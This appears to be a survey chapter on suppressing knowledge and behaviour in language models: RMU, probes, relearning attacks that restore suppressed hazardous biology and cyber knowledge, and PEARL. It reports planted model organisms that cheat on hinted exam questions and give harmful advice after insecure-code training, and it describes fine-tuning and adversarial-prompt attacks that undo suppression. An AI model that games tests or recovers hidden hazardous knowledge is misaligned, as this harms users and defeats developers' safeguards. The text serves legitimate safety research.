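In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied suppression in a network small enough to examine closely, with four layers and about 810,000 weights. They trained it on ordinary text with one planted sentence until it completed that sentence with probability 1.000, then edited the network to stop it from completing the sentence.

NPO and training towards "I don't know" both reduced the planted text's probability to less than one in ten million. Gradient ascent left that probability at 1.0 and ruined the network's predictions on other text.

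In a relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned edited versions of the network directly on the secret. The secret's probability rose above 0.90 after one to three updates, depending on which part of the network they had edited. Fine-tuning on background text that never mentioned the secret had almost no effect. After fifty updates, the secret's probability was still below 0.0026 in the edited network and below 0.016 in a network that started from random weights.

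The fast recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rupa and Andy give no matching figure for a network that had never learned the secret. Such a network might also learn one short string quickly. The background-text result did have a proper comparison. It differs from the result for copyrighted books, which came back after fine-tuning on other authors' novels. The reason may be that this network had not memorised the background text.

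### What a probe for memorised text detects

A linear probe still identified the planted secret with 100% accuracy after each of the five published suppression methods. But a probe trained on one memorised string and one control can succeed just by recognising the tokens. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that this makes a perfect score on a single secret almost automatic.

Their better test asks whether a probe can recognise memorised text it has never seen. They trained it on several pairs, each containing a passage the model had memorised and a rewritten version in the same style. The opening of the MIT software licence, "Permission is hereby granted", was paired with "Permission is explicitly denied". They then tested the probe on a pair they had left out and calculated

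gap = (accuracy on memorised against rewritten text) − (accuracy on two different rewrites)

The second term removes whatever success comes from telling any two similar passages apart. The gap averaged 0.32 over the layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The same model with random weights had a gap of 0.19, so more than half of the average came from something other than learning. However, the gap disappeared by the last layer in the random model but remained in the trained one.

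Rupa and Andy applied this test to a second tiny network with nine planted strings. They trained it to imitate the predictions of a clean network that had never memorised the strings, until it no longer recited any of them. The probe still scored 92.2% on it, compared with 66.1% on the clean network. Two networks could therefore behave alike but differ internally, as with Lee and colleagues' bilingual model.

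The probe detects a sign that text is familiar, which is apparently separate from whatever produces the words. When the researchers deleted the direction the probe relied on from Pythia's activations at one layer, the model still recited almost as well as before. The probe therefore does not show that anyone could get the text back.

Low probe accuracy can also mislead. Rupa and Andy designed a training method to make memorised and rewritten text look alike to a probe. In one test after training, a new probe got every answer wrong. Anyone could reverse those answers and be right every time, so an auditor who recorded 0% accuracy as complete erasure would be mistaken. The researchers therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

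A probe trained on text that Pythia had memorised in pretraining did no better than chance at recognising a string planted by fine-tuning. The two kinds of memory apparently differ inside the model, at least at this size. This is another reason not to assume that a method that works on TOFU's invented authors will work on real ones.

### Detecting suppressed knowledge without an attack

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a way to tell from activations alone whether a model knows about a subject. They take a question q, write a version a with the identifying name removed, and subtract the activations:

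Δv = h(q) − h(a)

The subtraction cancels much of what the two sentences share, such as their grammar. The differences for many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and in scattered directions if it doesn't. The researchers divided the questions into ten groups, averaged the differences in each group and measured how far apart the directions of the ten averages were.

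The study used Harry Potter as the known subject and TOFU's fictitious authors as the unknown one, on which all ten chat models scored 0%. The measure separated the two subjects in every model. A simpler explanation for part of the scatter may be that TOFU has only twenty questions per author, so the 100 test questions must have covered at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions all came from one fictional world. A set of questions about a single invented author would be a fairer comparison.

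Predicting whether suppressed knowledge will return is harder. Peleg and colleagues suppressed three well-known subjects in three models with five methods, then tried four kinds of attack. The more scattered the directions, the less the models revealed when given examples in the prompt, with a moderate rank correlation of about −0.51. The sign of the correlation changed with the type of attack. The measure could help a developer decide which models to test first, but it can't yet replace the tests.

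### What privacy law asks

The EU's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the European Data Protection Board, have said that a model can contain personal data even if its developer never meant it to. Their *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that it is still personal data when encoded mathematically.

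A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. Regulators decide case by case and must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. A company has a strong reason to meet this standard, because EU data protection law does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data.

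Good scores on direct questions address only part of the second risk. The attack by Au and colleagues needed only ordinary replies. For open-weight models, a regulator could reasonably count further fine-tuning among the likely means, although the opinion does not settle this. Relearning results would matter less when the fine-tuning data contains the secret, because whoever fine-tunes the model already has it. Deeb and Roger recovered facts that were missing from their fine-tuning data, which is much closer to the risk the regulators describe.

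Replacing a true answer with a false one may not solve the problem either, because an invented birthplace is still a statement about a real person. The EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model can be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

The opinion deals mainly with whether a model is anonymous and whether a company may lawfully train and use it. On deletion requests, Hutson and colleagues argue that output suppression often falls short of strict standards such as the EU's right to be forgotten. A company that suppresses outputs can promise how its model will behave, but not that the data is gone. They would set a high bar even for removal, since patterns learned from a person's data might still influence a model that passes comparison with a retrained one. They therefore treat unlearning as a partial remedy, to be combined with collecting less data, and want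 regulators to match the remedy to the harm. A regulator might require a company to suppress or remove particular data for a minor violation, and could order it to delete the whole model for a serious one.

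## Hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge

Knowledge that might help someone carry out a biological attack or break into computer systems is spread across thousands of documents, most of them written for legitimate research, so a developer can't start from a short list of sentences as they could when suppressing a private fact. The people a developer most wants to stop may also be willing to fine-tune an open-weight model to recover this knowledge. Much of the research in this area has therefore focused on developing suppression methods and trying to defeat them with relearning tests.

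### A proxy for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test whose less sensitive questions stand in for an exam on how to make a weapon, which researchers can't publish. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark's four-option multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

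The researchers sorted knowledge into three levels. The first is general science, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The third is directly dangerous detail, which they left out of the WMDP test. WMDP covers the second level, which is knowledge that leads up to the dangerous detail, resembles it or forms one part of it. They hope that a model without this knowledge will also lack the dangerous detail.

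A developer wants the WMDP score to fall to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while scores on general tests stay the same. The usual general test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

Li and colleagues note that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They consider a low score more informative, since a model that fails the test probably lacks the knowledge to help. That inference is reasonable if the model hasn't been trained to suppress its knowledge. After such training, a low score shows only that the model no longer picks the right multiple-choice answers.

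Deeb and Roger found that some of the questions test skills and others draw on the same facts, so they filtered the set for their own experiments.

Much of this knowledge is also useful to defenders, especially in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could give the public a suppressed model and give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the unrestricted one. In most of the tests below, the attacker has the weights, which is a harsher standard.

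### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues also introduced a suppression method, which an early version of their paper called CUT and later studies call representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It doesn't teach the model a refusal or any other answer. It scrambles the model's activations when the text is about a hazardous subject. The training works like this:

1. The trainers choose an early layer, such as layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model that several of these studies use. They draw a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and keep it fixed.
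2. They run the model on hazardous text and measure how far the layer's activations are from c·u, where c is a number that sets the size of the target.
3. They run it on harmless text and measure how far the same layer's activations have moved from those of the original model.
4. They adjust the weights to reduce both distances, then repeat from step 2.

The loss adds the two distances together:

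L_RMU(θ) = E_F[ mean_t ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_R[ mean_t ‖h_θ(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

Here h_θ(t) is the layer's activation at token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same token. E_F and E_R average over the forget and retain sets, mean_t averages over the tokens of a text, and α sets the weight of the harmless text.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the target c·u was (0, 6). A hazardous token with activation (3, 2) has a squared distance of 9 + 16 = 25 from the target. Moving it to (1, 5) cuts this to 2. If the same change in the weights moved a harmless token from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the second term would rise by α × 1. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set α to 1,200 in a close variant of RMU. At that value, the harmless token's small drift would add 1,200 to the loss, far more than the 23 saved on the hazardous token. The model therefore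 has to learn a change that affects hazardous text and almost nothing else.

The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up. A random direction is very unlikely to correspond to anything the model represents. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that, for activations with 4,096 numbers, puts the chance of u overlapping a given meaningful direction by more than 0.1 (on a scale where 1 is identical) at less than three in a billion. The direction has to stay fixed because pushing the activations in a new direction at every update would make the pushes largely cancel out.

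On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced the combined biology and cybersecurity score from 54.4% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 55.3%. But Dang and colleagues, following the original method, updated weights in just three layers. Any knowledge in the other layers remained and could still be accessed if those layers received usable input.

Dang and colleagues also replaced the random direction with meaningful ones. A direction associated with truthfulness suppressed WMDP knowledge almost as well as the random one and raised a TruthfulQA score from 39.0% to 44.9%. A direction associated with French made the model more than twice as likely to include French when it continued English text. RMU evidently pushes activations in a direction that the trainer can choose. They point out that this could be useful or a hidden risk, since somebody could use suppression training to introduce an unrelated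 change in behaviour.

Li and colleagues reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge. Later work showed that adversarial prompts could recover it. Deeb and Roger cite an RMU model that resisted automated attacks but failed against handwritten prompts.

### Training against a simulated adversary

If a model trained to withhold information still reveals it in response to new prompts, developers can train it against an adversary. Searching for adversarial prompts is slow because a prompt consists of separate tokens, which can't change gradually. But a prompt affects the answer only through the model's activations, so latent adversarial training disturbs the activations directly and uses gradients to find the most damaging disturbance.

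An early version for language models appeared in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Each training example has a request x, a safe answer y_s and a harmful answer y_h. An inner step looks for the disturbance δ that minimises

−log P(y_h | x, δ) − log( 1 − P(y_s | x, δ) )

which makes the harmful answer likely and the safe one unlikely. An outer step then keeps δ in place and changes the weights to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped. A further loss on harmless requests, with no disturbance, protects the model's ordinary behaviour.

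Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, applied the idea to forgetting. With gradient ascent as the suppression method, the objective is

min_θ { E_F[ max_{‖δ‖≤κ} log π_θ(y | x, δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ) }

Here y is the answer the model should withhold, κ limits the size of the disturbance δ, and λ weights the loss on the retain set. The inner maximum finds the permitted disturbance that makes the answer most likely, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the answer unlikely even under that disturbance. Yuan and colleagues added δ at layer 4 and optimized it for six steps before each weight update. They also made a version based on NPO.

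These are their results for Llama 3 8B on the real people in RWKU. Lower is better in the first column of scores and higher is better in the second.

| Training | Score on forbidden subjects | Score on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO with an adversary | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with a KL penalty on the retain set | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| The same, with an adversary | 19.5 | 69.4 |

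The adversary made the suppression much stronger, but the model also lost more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. General abilities hardly changed. Models trained with the adversary were also harder to attack with optimised strings of tokens, which raised their scores only about half as much as those of the ordinary NPO models.

Yuan and colleagues report that such attacks recovered information in 55.2% of questions, but the ordinary NPO models already scored about 40 with no attack, and the largest increase was 15.25 points. Feng and colleagues worried that in such tests the attack string might itself contain the answers. It can't have contained all of them here, because the attack still helped when Yuan and colleagues had optimised the string on questions about other people.

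Most of the extra computation in this training comes from the inner step. Six inner steps add six forward and backward passes through most of the network to every update on the forget set. More steps didn't always help, and too many made forgetting worse again. Even a random disturbance with no inner steps beat plain NPO, so some of the benefit takes almost no extra computation. The outer step needs no more computation than ordinary suppression training, though it also damages related knowledge.

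A disturbance of the activations imitates an unusual prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so some researchers disturb those instead. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the suppression loss, then trains the model to keep that loss low anyway:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} L_F(θ + ε)

where L_F is the suppression loss, ε is the change to the weights and ρ limits its size. SAM usually takes a single inner step, which roughly doubles the computing, but ε has as many numbers as the model has weights, so it needs more memory than δ. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, compared it with other methods, SAM sometimes reduced relearning slightly, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

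Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, disturb only the attention heads that seem most involved in the hazardous subject. Attention heads are the units within a layer that carry information between positions in the text. To find these heads, they freeze the model and train multipliers on the heads' outputs to make hazardous text more predictable. The heads whose multipliers change most are the most sensitive, and many of them were in layers 5 to 9. Training then alternates between an RMU update to the weights and an inner step that adjusts disturbances at those heads to bring back the original model's predictions.

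### Recovery from a few samples

Tian and Zhou tested their models by fine-tuning them on small numbers of samples from the hazardous biology texts. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.6%.

| Method | No samples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| DPO | 28.5 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
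| NPO | 30.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Tian and Zhou's method | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 57.8 |

Every method looked successful before fine-tuning, but most had failed after 20 samples. With RMU, the model answered about 400 more biology questions correctly after 20 samples, out of 1,273 by Dang and colleagues' count. The samples come from the same texts as the questions, so they could have taught the model some of these answers, but 20 passages could hardly contain all of them.

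Tian and Zhou's method lasted longer, but not indefinitely. Choosing the right heads may matter less than they suggest. Disturbing every head in the layer made the model slightly more resistant to 25 and 50 samples, though its suppression was weaker at the start.

The form of the fine-tuning data also affects these results. Tian and Zhou found RMU more resistant than an earlier study had. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning on the original texts, whereas the earlier researchers used material based on multiple-choice questions.

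### Relearning with held-out facts

Deeb and Roger's test more directly addresses the possibility that fine-tuning teaches the answers, because it asks only about facts missing from the fine-tuning data. They suppressed the facts as plain text but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method that blocked only the plain-text format would not pass. They considered only models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the retain set.

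The finding of at least 88% recovery included the WMDP questions and covered three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The 88% includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed would still score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026 with newer methods. Before suppression, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU. These are the scores on both after suppression.

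| Method | After suppression | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MLP Breaking trains some of a model's internal outputs to point in a different direction from the originals. CIR and MCU both rely on the observation that a few directions account for most of the variation in activations between texts, and that many texts share these directions. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary suppression mostly changes the activations along these dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. Changes along the many minor directions are more likely to last.

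With some simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of a change that relearning reverses along direction k:

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T)

where σ_k² is the amount of variation along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and a is a constant. Suppose a·T is 3. A direction with variance 1 recovers 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, while one with variance 0.01 recovers only 3%.

CIR therefore removes the dominant directions from the updates. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes them from the activations before calculating the loss. Adding MCU to RMU helped little, but adding it to CIR lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6%, so the choice of directions seems to matter. On the biology questions, the combined method scored 26.4% after relearning, hardly better than guessing.

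This is the best result against relearning in any of these studies of finished models, but MCU may not have removed the facts. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as holding information specific to individual samples, so MCU may instead hide each fact in a different place, where it would have to be recovered separately. Deeb and Roger's test could miss facts hidden this way.

### Related and unrelated samples

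Dang and colleagues varied the topic of the fine-tuning data. Their main test used the variant of RMU with a random direction, which had reduced Zephyr's biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five hazardous biology samples raised the score to 59.0%, and fine-tuning on five samples from the cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1%. Texts about computer security can't have taught the model biology, so this is very strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. A small number of general biology papers, chosen to exclude the hazardous topics, also restored the score.

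Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. Tian and Zhou found the same for a model trained with RMU, which scored only 31.5% on biology after 500 samples. In the same test, the score of a model trained with NPO rose to 60.2%. So whether unrelated fine-tuning restores information depends partly on the method used to suppress it.

These results seem to conflict with those for copyrighted books and Chinese political censorship, where unrelated data did restore withheld information. One likely reason is that both studies of RMU had also used Wikipedia text as retain data, so the suppression training had explicitly kept the activations normal on it. Further training on such text would probably do little to change the layers that RMU had altered. A better test would use kinds of unrelated text that the retain set didn't include, such as novels or computer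 code.

### Models that resist because they are broken

A model that has lost its general abilities also does badly after relearning, and a tester could easily mistake this for security. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) demonstrates the problem. The study applied 12 methods to Llama 3.1 8B and put 11 of the resulting models through the same relearning. The table shows three typical cases. The falls are relative to the original model's accuracy, and the related subjects are virology, college biology and computer security.

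| Method | Fall on WMDP | Fall on related subjects | Perplexity on Wikipedia, compared with the original | WMDP points regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | About the same | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | About 1,000 times as high | Between 0 and 1.2 |
| RSV | None | None | About the same | Almost none |

Gradient ascent ruined the model, which could no longer predict ordinary English and answered all questions at chance, including the hazardous ones. The last column alone would therefore make gradient ascent seem far more secure than RMU. The model treated with RSV, another suppression method, regained no hazardous knowledge because RSV had not suppressed any.

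Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for a sign of this inside the models. For each weight, they average the square of the loss's gradient over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the predictions are to that weight:

F_i = mean over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

They then measure how much the whole list of sensitivities changes with suppression on hazardous texts, related texts and Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, gradient ascent changed the list by 15.3% and RMU changed it by 0.2%. When the change on general text is large, low recovery may mean collapse.

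The measure doesn't show whether knowledge is gone, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge. It also sometimes failed to match the models' behaviour. DPO altered the sensitivities for related texts more than twice as much as for hazardous ones, yet accuracy on related subjects fell by only 6.6%. An ordinary general test detects a collapsed model nearly as well and is much simpler.

A method's results on one model may not carry over to another. With Ataee and Triantafillou's settings, RMU left Qwen3-32B essentially unchanged, but in Zephyr it disturbed related knowledge at least as much as hazardous knowledge.

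The warning applies to some of the results above. In Dang and colleagues' study, the version with the truthfulness direction appeared to resist five biology samples, scoring 25.3% afterwards. But its MMLU score had dropped from 54.9% to 47.4%, so at least part of that resistance may have been damage to the model. Cancelling the difference between its activations and the original model's brought its biology score back to 62.8%. MCU looks better because its MMLU score stayed at 64.7%. Tian and Zhou gave no general test scores for their method, but a model that recovered to 57.8% after 50 samples can't have collapsed completely.

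### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by removing hazardous documents before pretraining, which produces a model that comes close to the standard for removal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the effects of filtering last substantially longer than those of unlearning after pretraining.

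Filtering pretraining data doesn't help with models that have already been trained, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to repeat pretraining on filtered data. The classifier that selects documents lets some hazardous text through and removes some useful text. A user can also teach the model the missing material by fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues pointed out.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make that last step harder by combining filtering with suppression during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge and trained models of up to about a billion weights from scratch. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and they removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. The most medical quarter of what they removed became the forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one gradient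 ascent step on the forget set.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from PubMed. They counted how many tokens each model needed to match a model pretrained on everything at predicting such papers. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
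| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression during pretraining increased the required fine-tuning more than 20-fold. Applying RMU after pretraining added little at any model size. The advantage of suppression during pretraining grew with model size, although it is unclear from four small models whether this would continue at the size of a commercial one.

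Gradient ascent worked surprisingly well, given that it tends to wreck finished models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between the ascent steps keeps repairing useful predictions. None of the six other suppression losses they tested on the smallest model balanced resistance and general ability better. The model's predictions of general text hardly suffered, though it did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine, than with filtering alone.

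One of their experiments shows that a score before fine-tuning can be misleading. Training software uses running averages of past updates to compute the next one. When pretraining and suppression shared these averages, the smallest model appeared to lose about 23 times as much medical ability as when the averages were separate. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model was no more resistant overall. It had also lost far more of its biology knowledge.

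All these barriers are low in absolute terms. Every model caught up with the unfiltered one, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data. Anyone able to run such a model could afford that much fine-tuning.

The low figures may also partly reflect how resistance was measured. The resistance from filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of one novel, which is far too little text to teach a model medicine. The models were probably learning how research papers are written as well as what they contain. On medical exam questions, the model with suppression scored lower than the one with filtering alone through the end of fine-tuning, so some of the added resistance did concern medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi did not test hazardous subjects and don't claim that the results would carry over to them.

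## Suppressing a learned bad behaviour by reinforcement learning

He and colleagues compared supervised training, reinforcement learning and gradient ascent as ways to suppress a bad behaviour in the same models, then trained the models further to see how long the suppression lasted. The models had learned to cheat on exams or to give harmful advice, and neither behaviour involves a fact that a model could withhold. Applying the results to hidden information is therefore an inference, and some results carry over better than others.

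### Two planted behaviours

The researchers used two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B, and planted the behaviours by supervised fine-tuning.

The first model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at an answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. A hint might claim that a professor favours (E), or show grading code that accepts only (E). To create the training answers, they took ordinary reasoning by GPT-5, inserted a passage in which the model notices the hint and decides to follow it, and changed the final answer to match.

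They tested cheating on 200 other questions, asking each one with and without a hint:

cheating rate = (questions answered correctly without the hint but with the planted option when it is there) / (questions answered correctly without the hint)

The original GPT-OSS-20B already had a rate of 26.1%, presumably because chat models give some weight to the contents of a prompt. Training it to learn the bad behaviour raised the rate to 70.3%. The same training raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 19.8% to 71.9%.

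The second organism learned from 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code had security flaws. Betley and colleagues had shown that such training can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting that a bored user take expired medicines. GPT-4o-mini scored 800 answers to eight open questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as harmful. The organism gave harmful answers 29.5% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the original model. The effect was too weak in Qwen3-4B, so the main tests of harmful advice used only GPT-OSS-20B.

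The cheating has a known trigger, so the researchers targeted it with suppression data made up of 1,000 hinted questions, each followed by honest reasoning and the right answer. The harmful advice has no particular trigger, so for that organism they used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Group relative policy optimisation

GRPO, which several of the studies above used to suppress facts, is a simplified form of PPO. PPO trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect for each prompt. GRPO samples a group of answers to the prompt and uses their average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

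Leaving out some detail about individual tokens, the objective to maximise is

J(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ] − β · D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

where ρ = π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x). Here π_old is the model that wrote the answers, so ρ measures how much more likely answer y has become since then. A is the answer's advantage, calculated from its group's rewards as in RULE. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% likelier earns nothing extra, which discourages sudden large changes. The last term is the same penalty on drift as in Llama 2's training, though He and colleagues set β to zero in the cheating runs.

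Their GRPO runs used a reward of +1 for the right option, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else. Suppose the model answers a hinted question four times, choosing the right option once, the planted one twice and something else once. The mean reward is then −0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.82.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The right option | +1 | +1.59 |
| The planted option | −1 | −0.86 |
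| The planted option again | −1 | −0.86 |
| Some other wrong option | −0.2 | +0.12 |

Training makes the first answer much more likely, but it also makes the last one slightly more likely, even though it is wrong. The problem is worse in a group with no right answer. If the other three answers were all the planted option, the unrelated wrong answer would have an advantage of 1.73, the same as a right answer would have in its place.

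### Starting partway through a bad answer

He and colleagues' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), addresses a gap in ordinary GRPO. Once training has mostly suppressed a behaviour, nearly every sampled answer begins well, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad beginning. Qi and colleagues had traced shallow refusals to the same gap. PEARL fills it like this:

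1. Before training, the researchers sample 50 answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model and keep the bad ones.
2. At each training step, the model answers the prompt normally several times. It also continues from the openings of saved bad answers, cut off at random points.
3. A reward function scores only what the model itself adds. In the cheating runs, the score depends on the final option. In the harmful-advice runs, it is GPT-4o-mini's rating.
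4. Each starting point forms its own group, and training updates the weights according to the advantages within that group.

If p is the supplied opening, which is empty for a normal answer, the objective is

J(θ) = E[ π_θ(y|x, p) / π_old(y|x, p) · A(y) ] − β · D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Grouping answers by how they start affects which ones are reinforced most. For example, all four answers from the normal start might be right, while only two of the four continuations from a bad opening recover. PEARL discards the normal group because its rewards are all the same. In the other group, the recoveries have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Pooling all eight answers would give every right answer an advantage of 0.58, and most of the reinforcement would go to the easy answers from the normal start.

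Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, had developed a similar method for models that write out their reasoning. To show why it was needed, they made one 14-billion-parameter model continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and its share of safe replies fell from 67.8% to 47.6%. Their method starts the model from unsafe reasoning on harmful requests and from overcautious reasoning on harmless ones, to train it to recover from both mistakes. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this improved safety under adversarial prompts by an average of 21.0% and reduced false refusals. He and colleagues tested the idea under further fine-tuning.

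### Cheating and harmful advice after suppression

The comparison used about the same number of prompts and weight updates for each method. It included supervised training, GRPO, PEARL, and gradient ascent on the cheating answers combined with ordinary training on examples that had no hint. It also included a supervised version of PEARL, which follows each bad opening with a fixed sentence of regret and then a good answer, to test whether bad openings help without reinforcement learning.

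These are the averages of three runs for the cheating organism, in per cent. "Right" is the share of correct answers to hinted questions.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: right | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: right | Qwen3-4B: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 26.1 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Cheating organism | 14.0 | 70.3 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Supervised | 51.1 | 5.9 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| Supervised, from bad openings | 48.5 | 8.4 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
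| Gradient ascent | 31.8 | 44.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GRPO | 50.8 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 48.6 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 55.4 | 2.0 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

PEARL had the best balance of low cheating and high accuracy on both models. The differences on GPT-OSS-20B are small in absolute terms, because only about 115 of the 200 questions count toward the rate. A rate of 5.9% is about seven questions, and 2.0% is about two.

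All the successful methods also reduced cheating to well below the original model's rate, because they taught the model to distrust hints, which the original had never learned to do. The result fails the standard for removal, since anyone could distinguish it from a model that had never learned to cheat, but this failure is harmless.

Gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate on Qwen3-4B, but only because the model had stopped giving sensible answers to hinted questions, getting 0.7% of them right.

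GRPO on its own failed on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues attribute this to the sampled answers varying too little for the model to learn from them. One pass of supervised training fixed the problem by getting the model to answer honestly some of the time, while PEARL worked without that training. But a model that had learned nothing would not have changed, and this one's accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. The small penalty for unrelated wrong answers may have caused the drop, since GRPO can end up rewarding them. PEARL's runs left such answers out, so in the cheating tests PEARL differed from GRPO in its reward as well as its starting points, and the bad openings may not fully explain why it did better.

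The harmful-advice tests don't have this problem, because both methods used the same ratings. Supervised training reduced harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. The two kinds of reinforcement learning, each preceded by brief supervised training, reduced them to 3.2% (GRPO) and 1.0% (PEARL). GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward and judged the results, so the model might have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Three other models rescored the answers and also ranked PEARL first.

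### Retraining on the original bad data

He and colleagues then fine-tuned the suppressed models on the data that had planted the behaviour. For GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rates were:

| Suppression method | Before retraining | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Supervised, from bad openings | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
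| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

PEARL slowed the return of cheating but did not stop it. The other three methods had nearly the same results as one another, so neither bad openings nor reinforcement learning helped much alone.

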